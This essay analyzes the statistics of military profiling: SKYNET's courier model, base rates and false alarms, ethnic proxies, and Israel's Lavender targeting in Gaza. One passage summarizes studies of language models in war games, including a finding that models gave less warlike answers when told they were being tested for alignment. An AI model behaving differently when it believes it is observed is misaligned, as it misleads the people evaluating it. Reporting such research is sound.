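Bekker and colleagues propose a correction that gives more weight to the kinds of members who are less likely to be known. In the example, each known northern fighter would count as 2.5 fighters and each southern one as 25, which brings both districts back to 100. In their experiments, allowing for bias improved the models even when the researchers had to estimate the propensity scores, meaning each member's chance of being known. But the estimation needs a fair number of examples, and it works only if the chance of being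 known depends on fewer features than membership does. Weighting can't help with a kind of fighter the army has never caught, because there are no known examples to weight.

The same bias affects testing. Analysts usually test a model by hiding some of the known members and checking whether it finds them. If all the known members come from the same few networks, a good result shows that the model can find more people like those the army has already found. Positive-unlabeled learning also normally assumes that everyone labeled a member is one, which would not be true of records that count unidentified dead men as militants.

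### The NSA's search for couriers in Pakistan

SKYNET, a program of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the United States, is the fullest public example of such a system. Edward Snowden leaked two sets of slides about it. The set dated June 2012, which is in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describes a search for the couriers of Al Qaeda's senior leaders. The analysts wanted to know whether they could start with a "handful" of couriers' phones and find others that "behave similarly." They scanned about 55 million phone identifiers that had appeared in Pakistan and never left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The number of identifiers only approximates the number of people, since some people own several SIM cards and some families share one.

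The analysts used 80 features, covering daily routine, social network and travel, to compare how people used their phones. They did not follow chains of calls outward from known suspects, as investigators often do. Couriers, for example, connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani phone users, which meant they traveled more.

The analysts had seven pairs of identifiers for the known couriers, each made up of a phone number and the subscriber number of a SIM card. To test the model, they trained it on six pairs and checked whether it could find the seventh among 100,000 random phones. They repeated this with each pair left out in turn, and assumed that all the random phones belonged to innocent people. A copy of the slides from the ACLU, an American civil liberties organization, has the clearest version of the results. In the table, "tasked" phones are ones the agency was already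 monitoring.

| Method | False alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Tasked phones in the top 500 | Tasked phones in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 50% | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Distance from the average courier, all features | 20% | not given | not given |
| Distance from the average courier, outgoing activity only | 43% | not given | not given |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 5 | 1 |
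| Random forest, known couriers plus phones from intelligence reports | 0.008% | 21 | 6 |

The simple average was a poor detector, and it became "much worse" when the analysts limited the comparison to phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its close intelligence partners. A false alarm rate therefore depends on which people the model has to distinguish from the fighters. A courier is easier to tell apart from a foreign visitor than from a man who drives the same roads for a living.

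The random forest did far better, but the figures rest on very little data. Finding three or four couriers out of seven is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. A false alarm rate of 0.008 percent means eight phones in 100,000, and chance alone could have made it four or fifteen. Treating every random phone as innocent, which Bekker and Davis call the most naive way to handle unlabeled data, probably had little effect on these figures. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the random sample would contain about two of them, so perhaps one of the eight "false" alarms was a courier.

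The extra training data is more worrying. The analysts searched intelligence reports for the word "courier," collected the mobile numbers in them, and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. A number in such a report may belong to a courier, or to a courier's brother or landlord. The analysts' expectations of how couriers travel also shaped which examples they kept, so a model trained on those examples will associate such patterns with couriers whether or not couriers usually travel that way.

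Another measure, the mean reciprocal rank, got slightly worse. It is the average of one divided by each hidden courier's position in the ranking, so it depends mostly on the couriers nearest the top. It fell from 1/9.9 for the random forest trained on the known couriers to 1/14 after the analysts added the extra phones. Two high-ranked couriers could produce even the better figure. If one came second and another fifth, the average over all seven would be about one tenth, even if the other five were far down the list.

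The analysts were most encouraged that 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones, out of 55 million, were already under surveillance, which led them to believe they were "on the right track." A random list of 500 would have contained 0.64 such phones on average, so the model did about 33 times better than chance. That average also implies that the agency was already monitoring about 70,000 phones in Pakistan. But it could have been monitoring a phone for many reasons besides suspecting that its user was a courier. The 21 may also include phones used to train the model, since it seems likely that some of the extra training phones, whose numbers came from intelligence reports, were under surveillance too. The slides contain no evidence about how many of the other 479 phones belonged to couriers.

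The highest-scoring phone that had traveled to both Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's longtime bureau chief in Islamabad. A slide labeled him a member of Al Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who "works for Al Jazeera." The Intercept (2015) reported that he "absolutely" denied belonging to either group. He had interviewed Osama bin Laden more than once and received his taped messages for broadcast. Peter Bergen, a journalist who had known Zaidan for over a decade and had also interviewed bin Laden, said that by this standard any journalist who spent time with Al Qaeda would be a suspect. The visible part of the top 500 also included members of Pakistan's spy agency.

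In a narrow sense, the model worked. It flagged people who moved and communicated like couriers, as a reporter who travels to meet militants does. The more serious failure may have come before the model ran. Zaidan had a number in a U.S. database of suspected terrorists, which suggests that the government already had a file on him. Analysts who checked the match against that database would have found apparent confirmation. The presentation contains no evidence for the label, and the NSA declined to explain it.

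### From error rates to the number of people wrongly flagged

A false alarm rate of 0.18 percent sounds very low. How many innocent people it puts on a list depends on how many people the system scores and how rare the real members are. If p is the base rate, m the miss rate and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f)

The top of the fraction is the share of the population who are members and get flagged. The bottom is that share plus the share who are not members but get flagged.

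Nobody outside the agency knows how many couriers there were, so suppose there were 1,000 among the 55 million phones. At a miss rate of 50 percent, the model finds 500 of them. At a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, it also flags about 99,000 other phones, and precision is 0.5 percent. The better model, with a false alarm rate of 0.008 percent, flags about 4,400 others, which raises precision to about 10 percent but still means that about nine out of ten people on the list would not be couriers.

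The supposed number of couriers matters a great deal:

| Supposed couriers | Couriers found | Precision at 0.18% | Precision at 0.008% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.05% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.5% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 5% | 53% |

The test results are identical in every row, so an agency that knows its error rates but not its base rate can't tell whether a list is mostly right or almost entirely wrong. A high guess about the number of hidden enemies makes every match look more credible.

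If there were 1,000 couriers, the model would need a false alarm rate of about 0.0009 percent, or one phone in 110,000, for half of the phones it flagged to belong to couriers. The analysts could not have confirmed that rate by testing 100,000 random phones, because a model with that rate would produce, on average, less than one false alarm in the sample.

SKYNET's false alarm rate of 0.18 percent would probably be higher in an area where many fighters live. The rate was an average over people from all over Pakistan, most of whom had little in common with an Al Qaeda courier. In a valley where one man in ten is a fighter, the non-fighters share the fighters' roads, markets and relatives, so the model would flag more of them. A defender of profiling could argue that armies seldom search an entire country for a few hundred people, and that the formula gives a precision of 97 percent in such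 a valley. But that figure assumes the model still misses 50 percent of fighters and flags only 0.18 percent of non-fighters. An army would have to measure the false alarm rate among the fighters' neighbors before relying on the model there.

### What the slides show about killing

Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was the best-known critic of the program. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes him as saying that there were "very few 'known terrorists'" to train and test the model on, and that the assessment would be worthless if the agency had used the same records for both. He called it "bad science."

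Ball's point about the small number of examples is clearly correct, but it is less clear whether the agency tested the model on records it had also used for training. The analysts hid each courier from the model before testing it on that courier, so they avoided the obvious form of this mistake. But they trained the model to tell couriers from 100,000 random phones and also reported results on 100,000 random phones. If these were the same phones, the reported false alarm rates are far too low, because a random forest can come close to memorizing its training examples. The model would then wrongly flag a larger share of the other 55 million phones.

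Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarizes Ball's objection that a flaw in the training made the results "ridiculously optimistic," and suggests that many of the 2,500 to 4,000 people killed by drones since 2004 may have been innocent. Martin Robbins disputed this kind of account in The Guardian. Just Security reports that he questioned whether and how anyone had used SKYNET's output to choose targets.

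Robbins has the stronger argument. No public evidence connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike. The findings in the slides were labeled preliminary in June 2012, after the drone campaign in Pakistan peaked in 2009–2010, so the model they describe cannot have selected most of the people killed. A list with 99,000 false alarms was also far longer than any list of people the CIA was killing. An agency looking for a courier usually wants to follow him. The Intercept notes that the CIA found bin Laden by using calling patterns to track one of his couriers. If the CIA had killed that courier early, it would have lost the trail.

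The other leaked presentation, also in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), supports this reading. It lists the courier models as one tool among several, alongside searches for repeated trips, frequent changes of SIM card and phones that only received calls. It also describes a "human in the loop" who evaluates the travel reports and sets priorities. For finding leads, even a precision of 10 percent would be remarkable, about 5,600 times better than choosing phones at random. An analyst can look at ten phones and discard nine. Zaidan might have been a useful lead to bin Laden, though it is troubling for a government to spy on a journalist.

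Phone data may still have played a part in killing. Hayden, who had led the NSA before the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata," meaning records of calls and locations rather than the content of calls. Just Security thought such analysis was most likely one of several sources behind a strike, with some uncertainty entering at each stage. If so, the danger is that a list good enough for deciding whom to watch is used to decide whom to attack. The scores would look the same for both purposes, but a false alarm that would waste an analyst's afternoon in surveillance would kill someone in a strike.

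### Moving the cut-off

The SKYNET analysts reported very low false alarm rates "if we're allowed to miss half of them." A commander who is unwilling to miss half can lower the cut-off, which adds real members to the list but also more people who merely resemble them.

An invented example shows how the numbers can move. Suppose an army scores a million people, of whom 10,000 are fighters.

| Cut-off | People on the list | Fighters | Others | Precision | Fighters missed |
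|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Middle | 15,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 40% | 40% |
| Low | 50,000 | 8,000 | 42,000 | 16% | 20% |

Precision falls as the cut-off is lowered because everyone added has a lower score than everyone already on the list. If higher scores do indicate a higher chance of being a fighter, a smaller share of the people added are fighters. The decline is steeper than it appears in the precision column, which averages over the whole list. Moving from the high to the middle cut-off adds 11,000 people, of whom 3,000, or 27 percent, are fighters. Moving from the middle to the low one adds 35,000, of whom only 2,000, or 6 percent, are fighters. A commander who is told only that the longest list is 16 percent accurate could therefore overestimate the share of fighters among the last 35,000 people added.

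SKYNET's results show a mild version of this. With the extra training data, 6 of the top 100 phones were tasked (6 percent), compared with 15 of the next 400 (just under 4 percent). In the earlier version, the rate was 1 percent in both the top 100 and the top 500. Precision usually falls as the cut-off is lowered, though not necessarily evenly, and a model can also be wrong about the people it ranks highest. Zaidan scored so high that raising the cut-off would have removed nearly everyone else from the list of suspects before him.

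An army has a real military reason to choose a lower cut-off. At the high setting in the example, 7,000 fighters stay off the list, and some of them will go on to kill soldiers or civilians. Deciding how many wrongly flagged people an army should accept for each extra fighter listed is a moral and legal judgment that the data cannot settle.

Finding better targets takes time, because an army has to recruit informants, translate more intercepts or investigate more people. It can get more targets just by changing the cut-off, without new evidence about anyone and without revising its legal definition of a fighter. In the example, going from 4,000 names to 50,000 could take a few seconds. Intelligence sources cited in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) allege that Unit 8200 made a broadly similar change to Lavender, loosening its search parameters in the first weeks of the Gaza war.

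Pressure to lower the cut-off can also grow without any new order. Suppose the army in the example starts with the high setting and attacks the people on that list faster than its analysts can find new suspects. To keep up the pace of strikes, it has to move to the middle setting. That list has a precision of 40 percent overall, but the army has already attacked the top 4,000 people on it. Almost three in four of the remaining 11,000 are not fighters.

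## How ordinary behavior comes to stand for ethnicity, religion or kinship

The people a model wrongly flags as fighters are mostly those who live much as the fighters do. If the fighters come mainly from one community, the system can therefore select people by ethnicity or religion, even if its database records neither.

### Routes from behavior to group

Phone data contains proxies for many traits besides being a fighter. A phone's location at night reveals its owner's home village. Its language setting, the names in its contact list, weekly visits to a mosque or church and a yearly trip to a shrine can be clues to ethnicity or religion. Software can single out a group even if its developers didn't choose these features. If most known fighters come from three villages, software that searches for what they have in common will identify those villages.

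Other proxies are misleading because developers don't know local habits. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of prepaid phone cards, which a developer might treat as a sign of an enemy although migrant workers commonly use them. Men moving around with rifles may be fighters, or in some places hunters or guests at a celebration.

Contact networks can single out a community even when the data doesn't record ethnicity, religion or kinship. Relatives and neighbors call one another, so one person on a target list connects a whole family to the list. If people marry and do business mostly within their own community, most of their connections stay inside it.

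Mistakes in the training data can have a similar effect. An armed group that governs territory also employs teachers, clerks and rescue workers. If an army labels these employees as members of the group, as one reportedly did with civil defense workers in the data used to train Lavender, the model learns to treat the routines of public employees as signs of membership. It will then give high scores to other public employees, and if most of them belong to one community, most of the people wrongly flagged will too.

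Heavier surveillance of one community adds to this problem, because an army can only count the contacts it has recorded. Suppose it records every call in one town and a quarter of the calls in another. A man who phoned a listed cousin once will show up as a contact in the first town, but has only a one-in-four chance of showing up in the second.

### Two communities with the same number of fighters

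The effect can be large. In an invented example, two communities each have 100,000 adults and 500 fighters. A system that relies heavily on contact with people already on a list finds 80 percent of the fighters in both.

| | First community | Second community |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Non-fighters | 99,500 | 99,500 |
| False alarm rate | 2% | 8% |
| Non-fighters flagged | 1,990 | 7,960 |
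| Precision | 17% | 5% |

The second community has no more fighters than the first, but it accounts for four-fifths of the people wrongly flagged.

The size of families could explain the gap. Suppose the army starts with 100 known fighters in each community and flags everyone in regular contact with one of them. If each known fighter is in regular contact with 20 non-fighters in the first community and 80 in the second, where extended families live close together, the rule wrongly flags about 2,000 people in the first and 8,000 in the second. (This ignores people who know more than one fighter.) But the totals would be the same if known fighters in both communities had 20 such contacts each and the army, watching the second community more closely, had started with 400 known fighters there. An analyst who saw only the totals couldn't tell whether family size or closer surveillance had caused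 the gap.

The gap widens much further if the army adds everyone it flagged to the list and applies the rule again. In the first community, 2,390 listed people with 20 contacts each can lead to at most 47,800 others, about half the community. In the second, 8,360 people with 80 contacts each have about 669,000 contacts, or almost seven for every adult. Many of those contacts would overlap within families, but the rule could still reach most of the community in two rounds.

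### Why deleting the ethnicity field does not help

Deleting ethnicity from the database would change nothing in this example, because the rule never used it. A model that did use ethnicity could often still infer it from other features after the deletion. Suppose 90 percent of the second community live in the eastern district, compared with 10 percent of the first, and 80 percent of the second community have a certain type of family name, compared with 10 percent of the first. Among people in the eastern district, members of the second community outnumber members of the first by nine to one. If names and districts are unrelated within each community, the ratio rises to 72 to one among people in the district who also have such a name. Someone with both features then has about a 99 percent chance of belonging to the second community.

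Software can single out an ethnic group without identifying anyone's ethnicity, by adding points for proxies such as a person's district and name. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, a 2025 report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warns that AI systems may find correlations in proxies that their designers never intended. An army could remove proxies from the data along with ethnicity, but the model would then lose much of its ability to find fighters, because proxies such as travel and contacts also distinguish a courier from a farmer.

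Without a field for ethnicity, it is also harder to see the difference between the communities. A test of the whole system would show a false alarm rate of 5 percent and a precision of about 7 percent, but not that people in one community were four times as likely to be wrongly flagged. But a register of everyone's ethnicity is itself dangerous, as the use of personal data against Uyghurs in Xinjiang has shown.

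Auditors could avoid most of that danger by using a sample. They could ask 1,000 randomly chosen adults in each community which group they belong to, withhold the answers from the army, and check how many of those adults the system had flagged. In the example, they would expect about 24 in the first community and 84 in the second, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Since only about five people in each sample would be fighters, nearly all of the gap would come from false alarms. However, people in a war zone may not want to answer such questions, especially if they suspect who is asking.

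### Equal error rates or equal precision

An army that found such a gap would have to decide which measure to make equal. In the example this is easy, because both communities have the same base rate. Reducing the second community's false alarm rate to 2 percent would give both the same error rates and the same precision. Raising the first community's rate to 8 percent would also make them equal, but it would wrongly flag 5,970 more people without reducing false alarms in the second community.

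If the base rates differ, the two kinds of equality conflict with each other. Suppose the second community has 2,000 fighters instead of 500, and the system still finds 80 percent of the fighters in each community.

| What the army makes equal | False alarm rate, first community | False alarm rate, second community | Precision, first community | Precision, second community |
|---|---|---|---|---|
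| Error rates | 2% | 2% | 17% | 45% |
| Precision | 0.5% | 2% | 45% | 45% |

If the system's error rates are the same in both communities, a flag is much weaker evidence against someone from the first. Equalizing precision instead would make a flag equally strong evidence in both, but non-fighters in the second community would be four times as likely to be flagged as those in the first.

Better software would not remove the conflict unless it were perfect. Using the same symbols as before, with p for the base rate, m for the miss rate and f for the false alarm rate, the formula for precision can be rearranged as

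f / (1 − m) = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision

If precision is the same in both communities but p differs, the right-hand side differs between them, so the left-hand side must differ too. The communities therefore cannot have both the same false alarm rate and the same miss rate. The main exception is a system with no false alarms, which has a precision of 100 percent everywhere.

For a decision to attack, precision seems more important than the false alarm rate, because the legal test is how sure the attacker is about a particular person. The false alarm rate better measures the system's effect on a community. But a precision of 45 percent means that most of the people flagged are not fighters, which is far below the "reasonable certainty" that NATO asks for, even if the errors are spread evenly across groups.

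The base rates are also uncertain, and heavier surveillance can make a community appear to have more fighters. A commander could then defend a higher false alarm rate in that community as necessary for equal precision, when the army had simply watched it more closely.

### Warnings about military systems

Published work on bias in military AI consists mostly of warnings. *Does Military AI Have Gender?* (2021), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), reported that evidence of bias was easy to find in civilian AI but that there was less research on military uses. The situation has improved only a little. SIPRI drew on earlier literature, five interviews and a workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases, but did not test a targeting system. The International Committee of the Red Cross has published blog posts on the subject, including Bode and Bhila's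 *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (2024) and the one by Bruun and Bo, but outside academics wrote them and they are not the Committee's findings.

Blanchard and Bruun (2024), in *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, trace bias to inequalities in society, developers' choices, and use in situations the developers did not foresee. Such situations can arise when war changes the population. SIPRI cites figures showing that people with disabilities make up about 16 percent of a population in peacetime and up to 30 percent during conflict. A system trained on prewar data could misread a deaf man who does not react to a shouted order, or fail to recognize someone in a wheelchair as a person.

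Failing to notice civilians can be as deadly as mistaking them for fighters. If an army uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are near a target, it will undercount people without phones, who are likely to be poor, very old or very young. The army could then approve a strike that it would have rejected had it known they were there.

*Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Mohan and Cho, 2024) recommends training data broken down by gender and a gender review of new weapons. A roundtable of 36 experts warned that demographic proxies and incomplete data could amplify gender bias (DCAF, *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems*, 2026). Men are probably at greater risk of being mistaken for fighters, given that the United States reportedly counted military-age males as fighters in its Pakistan strikes. Women, children and disabled people may be more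 likely to be missed in counts of who is present. No army is known to have published a targeting system's error rates by ethnicity, gender or age, so outsiders cannot tell how large these effects are.

Training systems on data that represents local minorities, dialects and family structures is a common recommendation, but it could make things worse. SIPRI suggests it while acknowledging that collecting the data may require more surveillance of the people concerned. Better data might reduce false alarms in a minority district, but it would also give the army a more detailed record of who belongs to the minority and who is related to whom.

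### Tests of language models in simulated wars

Researchers have measured the behavior of language models, which they can test without an army's permission. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) had three models play out an air conflict between six unnamed nations. In each game, one model controlled all six nations for 14 turns. Every turn, it chose three actions for each nation from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes on military, civilian or dual-use targets (those that serve both soldiers and civilians, such as ports and power stations).

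To look for regional bias, Drinkall set the conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East and kept everything else the same. Each model played ten games per region, for a total of 90 games across all models.

| Model | Civilian targets struck per game | Games with at least one such strike | Dual-use targets struck per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.43 |
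| GPT-4o | 1.50 | about 33% | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.77 |

Region had no statistically significant effect on strikes against civilian targets, but it did affect strikes against dual-use targets. Gemini-2.5 chose 82 percent more dual-use targets in the Middle East, and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe, than in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 chose 48 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. GPT-4o's differences were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

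Ten games per region is a small sample, so the result for civilian targets is only weak evidence that the models were unbiased. Half the options were strikes, which may also have encouraged violence. The models chose kinds of buildings and gatherings to hit, and the scenarios named the region but not the nations, so the experiment could not show whether a model would treat the same behavior as more suspicious in a member of one ethnic group than in a member of another.

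*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test, gave nine models 136 scenarios based on conflicts since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed. When the law of war constrained a decision, the share of advice that complied ranged from 92 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 to 31 percent for Llama-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a laptop. Compressing the small model further, as an army might to fit it on a field device, cut its score to 7.5 percent. Three of the tested models also acted as judges, using checklists designed by military lawyers, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

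In *WARBENCH*, the commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, while no model refused a scenario set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was comparable. *WARBENCH* had removed the names from the scenarios, so the models apparently recognized the conflict from the remaining details. Deleting an ethnicity field fails for the same reason, because the remaining data can still reveal ethnicity.

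Swapping names in otherwise identical cases is a more direct test of unequal treatment. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera et al., 2026) presented seven models with invented violations of international law by one country against another, then reversed the roles and compared the answers. A judge model scored the differences from 0 to 15. All seven models were 0.5 to 2.1 points less consistent about pairs of countries in conflict or tension than about fictional or uncontested pairs. China–Taiwan and Russia–Ukraine produced some of the largest differences. In some models, much of the gap arose because they rejected the story as untrue when one country was the aggressor but accepted it when the other was.

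In *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, Choi, Choi and Jang (2026) found that four language models were biased against China and Russia and toward the United States, Britain and France, relative to a baseline drawn from United Nations Security Council records.

These experiments concern countries and legal judgments, but *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) measured something closer to a false alarm rate, which varied by location. One model, Gemma, labeled 11 percent of battles between armed groups in Nigeria as attacks on civilians, and 18 percent in neighboring Cameroon. It never labeled an attack on civilians as a battle, which would be the more dangerous mistake in targeting. Even so, an army that had tested the model only in Nigeria would have underestimated how often it mislabeled battles in Cameroon.

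Testing in a single language can mislead in the same way. *WarBias* (2026) tested six models for stereotypes about veterans and people displaced by war. In Ukrainian, four preferred stereotypical sentences about at least one of these groups, most strongly about displaced people. Results for the same sentences in English were mostly balanced.

Models may also behave better when told they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding one sentence saying they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. An army that gives a model a recognizable ethics test before deployment may therefore get more reassuring answers than the model will give in use.

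Unlike language models, systems such as SKYNET score records instead of writing answers. The experiments show that a country's identity can change a language model's judgment about war, but they can't be used to estimate how many people from a given community would end up on a target list.

### Compared with soldiers and area bombardment

Defenders of profiling can reply that the alternatives are often worse. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot a driver because of his beard, and an artillery barrage kills whoever happens to live in the area. Bruun and Bo, who are critical of military AI, acknowledge that unconscious bias led armed forces to make disastrous decisions long before they had AI.

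Even a poor profile can distinguish fighters from non-fighters better than no profile. In the first version of the two-community example, the list for the second community contains about 20 non-fighters for every fighter, compared with 199 in the community as a whole. An army that was going to kill people there anyway would kill far fewer non-fighters per fighter by using the list than by shelling at random.

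Software is also easier to examine than a soldier. An auditor can change only the home village or family name in a record and see whether the score changes, but cannot repeat a soldier's decision at a checkpoint with only the driver changed.

The strength of this argument depends on what the army would have done without the list. If it would have shelled the district, the list may save lives. But if it would have had no reason to attack most of the 8,360 people flagged in the second community, the list creates new targets. An army can also combine the two methods by using a profile to choose a man and a large bomb to kill him at home, in which case the list's precision does little to protect his neighbors.

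Testing the argument would require case files on people whose status investigators had later established independently, including people no one had flagged. Soldiers or analysts would judge the files without the software, the software would score them, and other analysts would judge them with the software's help. Researchers could then compare false alarm rates and precision for each community. Drinkall had no human players to compare the models with and recommends such a comparison for future work.

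An experiment of this kind would show who judges better, but not how an army behaves once it has the software. Studying that would require strike records from before and after the army adopted the software, including the number of attacks, the reason for choosing each target, and the identity and community of everyone killed. If civilians made up a smaller share of the dead afterward, that would support the defenders of profiling, unless the army had carried out so many more attacks that it killed more civilians overall.

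## Gaza: a scored database of people used for targeting

The Israeli military has published no such records for Gaza. Most of what outsiders know about its targeting software comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. The war began on October 7, 2023, when Hamas-led militants killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and abducted about 240. The officers spoke to journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. Abraham shared their accounts with The Guardian before publication, so the British newspaper's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) relies largely on the same six people and is not separate confirmation. All six are anonymous, and they disagree on some details.

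### From a few dozen commanders to every fighter

The officers said that in earlier wars the army called a senior operative a "human target" if it could kill him at home even when civilians were around. The list of human targets held a few dozen people. Adding a name took a long time because an officer had to cross-check evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing and find out where he lived and when he was there, and a legal adviser had to sign off.

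After October 7, the army decided to treat members of Hamas's military wing of any rank as human targets. People, not software, made this decision, and it is lawful if one accepts the broad American view that membership in a hostile armed group is enough to make someone a target. An officer whom +972 calls A., who objected to much of what followed, thought that killing any Hamas soldier was "clearly permitted." But B., a senior officer, said the army "didn't know who the junior operatives were" because Israel had not routinely tracked them before the war.

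Politicians also demanded more targets. The opinion article *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. Halevi replied that there were not that many approved targets. Netanyahu said he did not care about targets and told him to bring down buildings. By November 10, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets, more than twice as many as in the 51-day war of 2014.

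That total includes buildings as well as people, and the army used different software for each. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures that militants may be using, while Lavender deals with people. Nobody has published how many of the 15,000 targets came from each system.

### Scores, cut-offs and a check of 20 seconds

According to the officers, Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza, which had about 2.3 million residents, a score from 1 to 100. The score rates how likely a person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The system learns the features of known operatives and looks for them in everyone else. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Rainer Rehak, a computer scientist who co-wrote a legal and technical analysis of Lavender, identifies this method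 as positive-unlabeled learning. That fits the officers' description, but they did not explain the algorithm.

The best on-the-record support for their account is the lecture Colonel Yoav gave in 2023, before the war. He said analysts start with a known subgroup, work out its members' close circle of contacts, calculate features and then rank people. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said these methods helped find at least two Hamas squad commanders during the May 2021 fighting in Gaza and produced 200 new targets in ten days. Similar work had sometimes taken almost a year. If analysts begin with a close circle, the first people they consider are fighters' relatives and friends.

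The colonel did not name Lavender, and he stressed that people make the final decisions. When +972 Magazine quoted him on determining the threshold, it added the words "at which to attack a target" in brackets. His own words would equally fit a threshold for deciding whom to investigate.

The officers said the army varied the score required for an attack. B. said the system flagged 37,000 people at its peak, but the number kept changing because it depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is." On days when the army ran out of people with high enough scores, superiors shouted for more targets and the army attacked people with lower scores. At times the army also defined an operative more broadly, and the system began to flag police officers and civil defense workers. B. thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them because they helped the Hamas government but did not really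 endanger soldiers.

The list could be lengthened in two separate ways: lowering the cut-off adds people who resemble fighters less, while broadening the definition changes the kind of person the model identifies. The broader definition seems to have started in the training data. A source who had worked with the data science team said the data included civil defense workers and employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants.

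Lavender also flagged militants' relatives, people who shared an operative's name and nickname, and people using a phone that an operative had once owned. War probably made such mistakes more common. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, which developed Lavender, lists changing phones every few months and moving house often among the incriminating features for a "target machine." If Lavender used these features, bombing would have raised the scores of ordinary people, who lost phones or lent them to relatives and fled from one address to another.

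For about the first two weeks of the war, Lavender was an auxiliary tool. Intelligence staff then checked a sample of several hundred flagged people by hand and found the system 90 percent accurate, and the army approved its general use. After that, the officers said, their superiors expected them to treat its output almost as an order, without looking at the underlying intelligence. They still had to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups' military wings have no women, so any flagged woman was a mistake. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and said that he had "zero added value as a human."

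Listening for a male voice catches only one kind of error. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes occurred when a target had given his phone to his son, an older brother or another man, all of whom would pass the check.

### From a name to a family home

The army could link almost everyone in Gaza to a house, so it found listed men with tracking programs, one of them called Where's Daddy?, that alerted an officer when a man came home. An officer would copy hundreds of names from Lavender's list into the tracking system and wait. The first names were several thousand members of Hamas's elite force, anti-tank fighters and people who had taken part in the October 7 attack. One officer said the list eventually covered "everyone" Lavender had flagged, including some minors. Another officer once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped.

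Officers interviewed for *NAZA*, a 2026 documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor, said that the words "daddy's home," picked up by a child's phone, were enough to trigger a strike (Balmer, 2026, *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*). But the alert could come too early, or the target could leave again before the strike. Abraham and Szor (2026) write in *‘NAZA’* that in many cases the target was not in the house at all.

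Three of the six officers said the army killed junior targets only with unguided bombs, to save its expensive ones. The army therefore avoided striking junior targets in high-rises but would bring down a house of a few floors on everyone inside. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) responded that such bombs are standard weapons and that its pilots use them with "a high level of precision," but a precisely aimed bomb can still destroy the whole house.

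By these accounts, the army set a fixed number of civilians it could kill in a strike on a junior target. One officer put it at up to 20. B. recalled that it was 15 in the first week, later fell to five, which made it hard to attack whenever a whole family was home, and then rose again. For senior commanders the army accepted far more. B. said it expected to kill over 100 civilians in a strike on one battalion commander, and another source gave a figure of about 300 for a brigade commander. An American general who had helped run the air campaign against the Islamic State said the number for a low-level commander in that war was typically zero, and that he needed special permission from the head of U.S. Central Command for a strike expected to kill 15.

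It is unclear how long the bombing of junior men lasted. An officer called E. said it stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs for a possible war with Hezbollah in Lebanon. That is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war, or with the account of the officer who said the tracking list grew to tens of thousands a few weeks later. B. said "we took out thousands of people," but no one has said exactly how many of the 37,000 the army attacked.

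### The Israeli military's account

The military published a description of its systems in June 2024 and last updated it on October 19, 2026. The IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that organizes and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. It says that being in the database is not enough to make someone a target. An intelligence analyst must identify each target, and an authorized intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the expected civilian harm. The rules do not allow strikes "on a category basis." The military describes a similar process for the Gospel, which it says only suggests objects for an analyst to examine.

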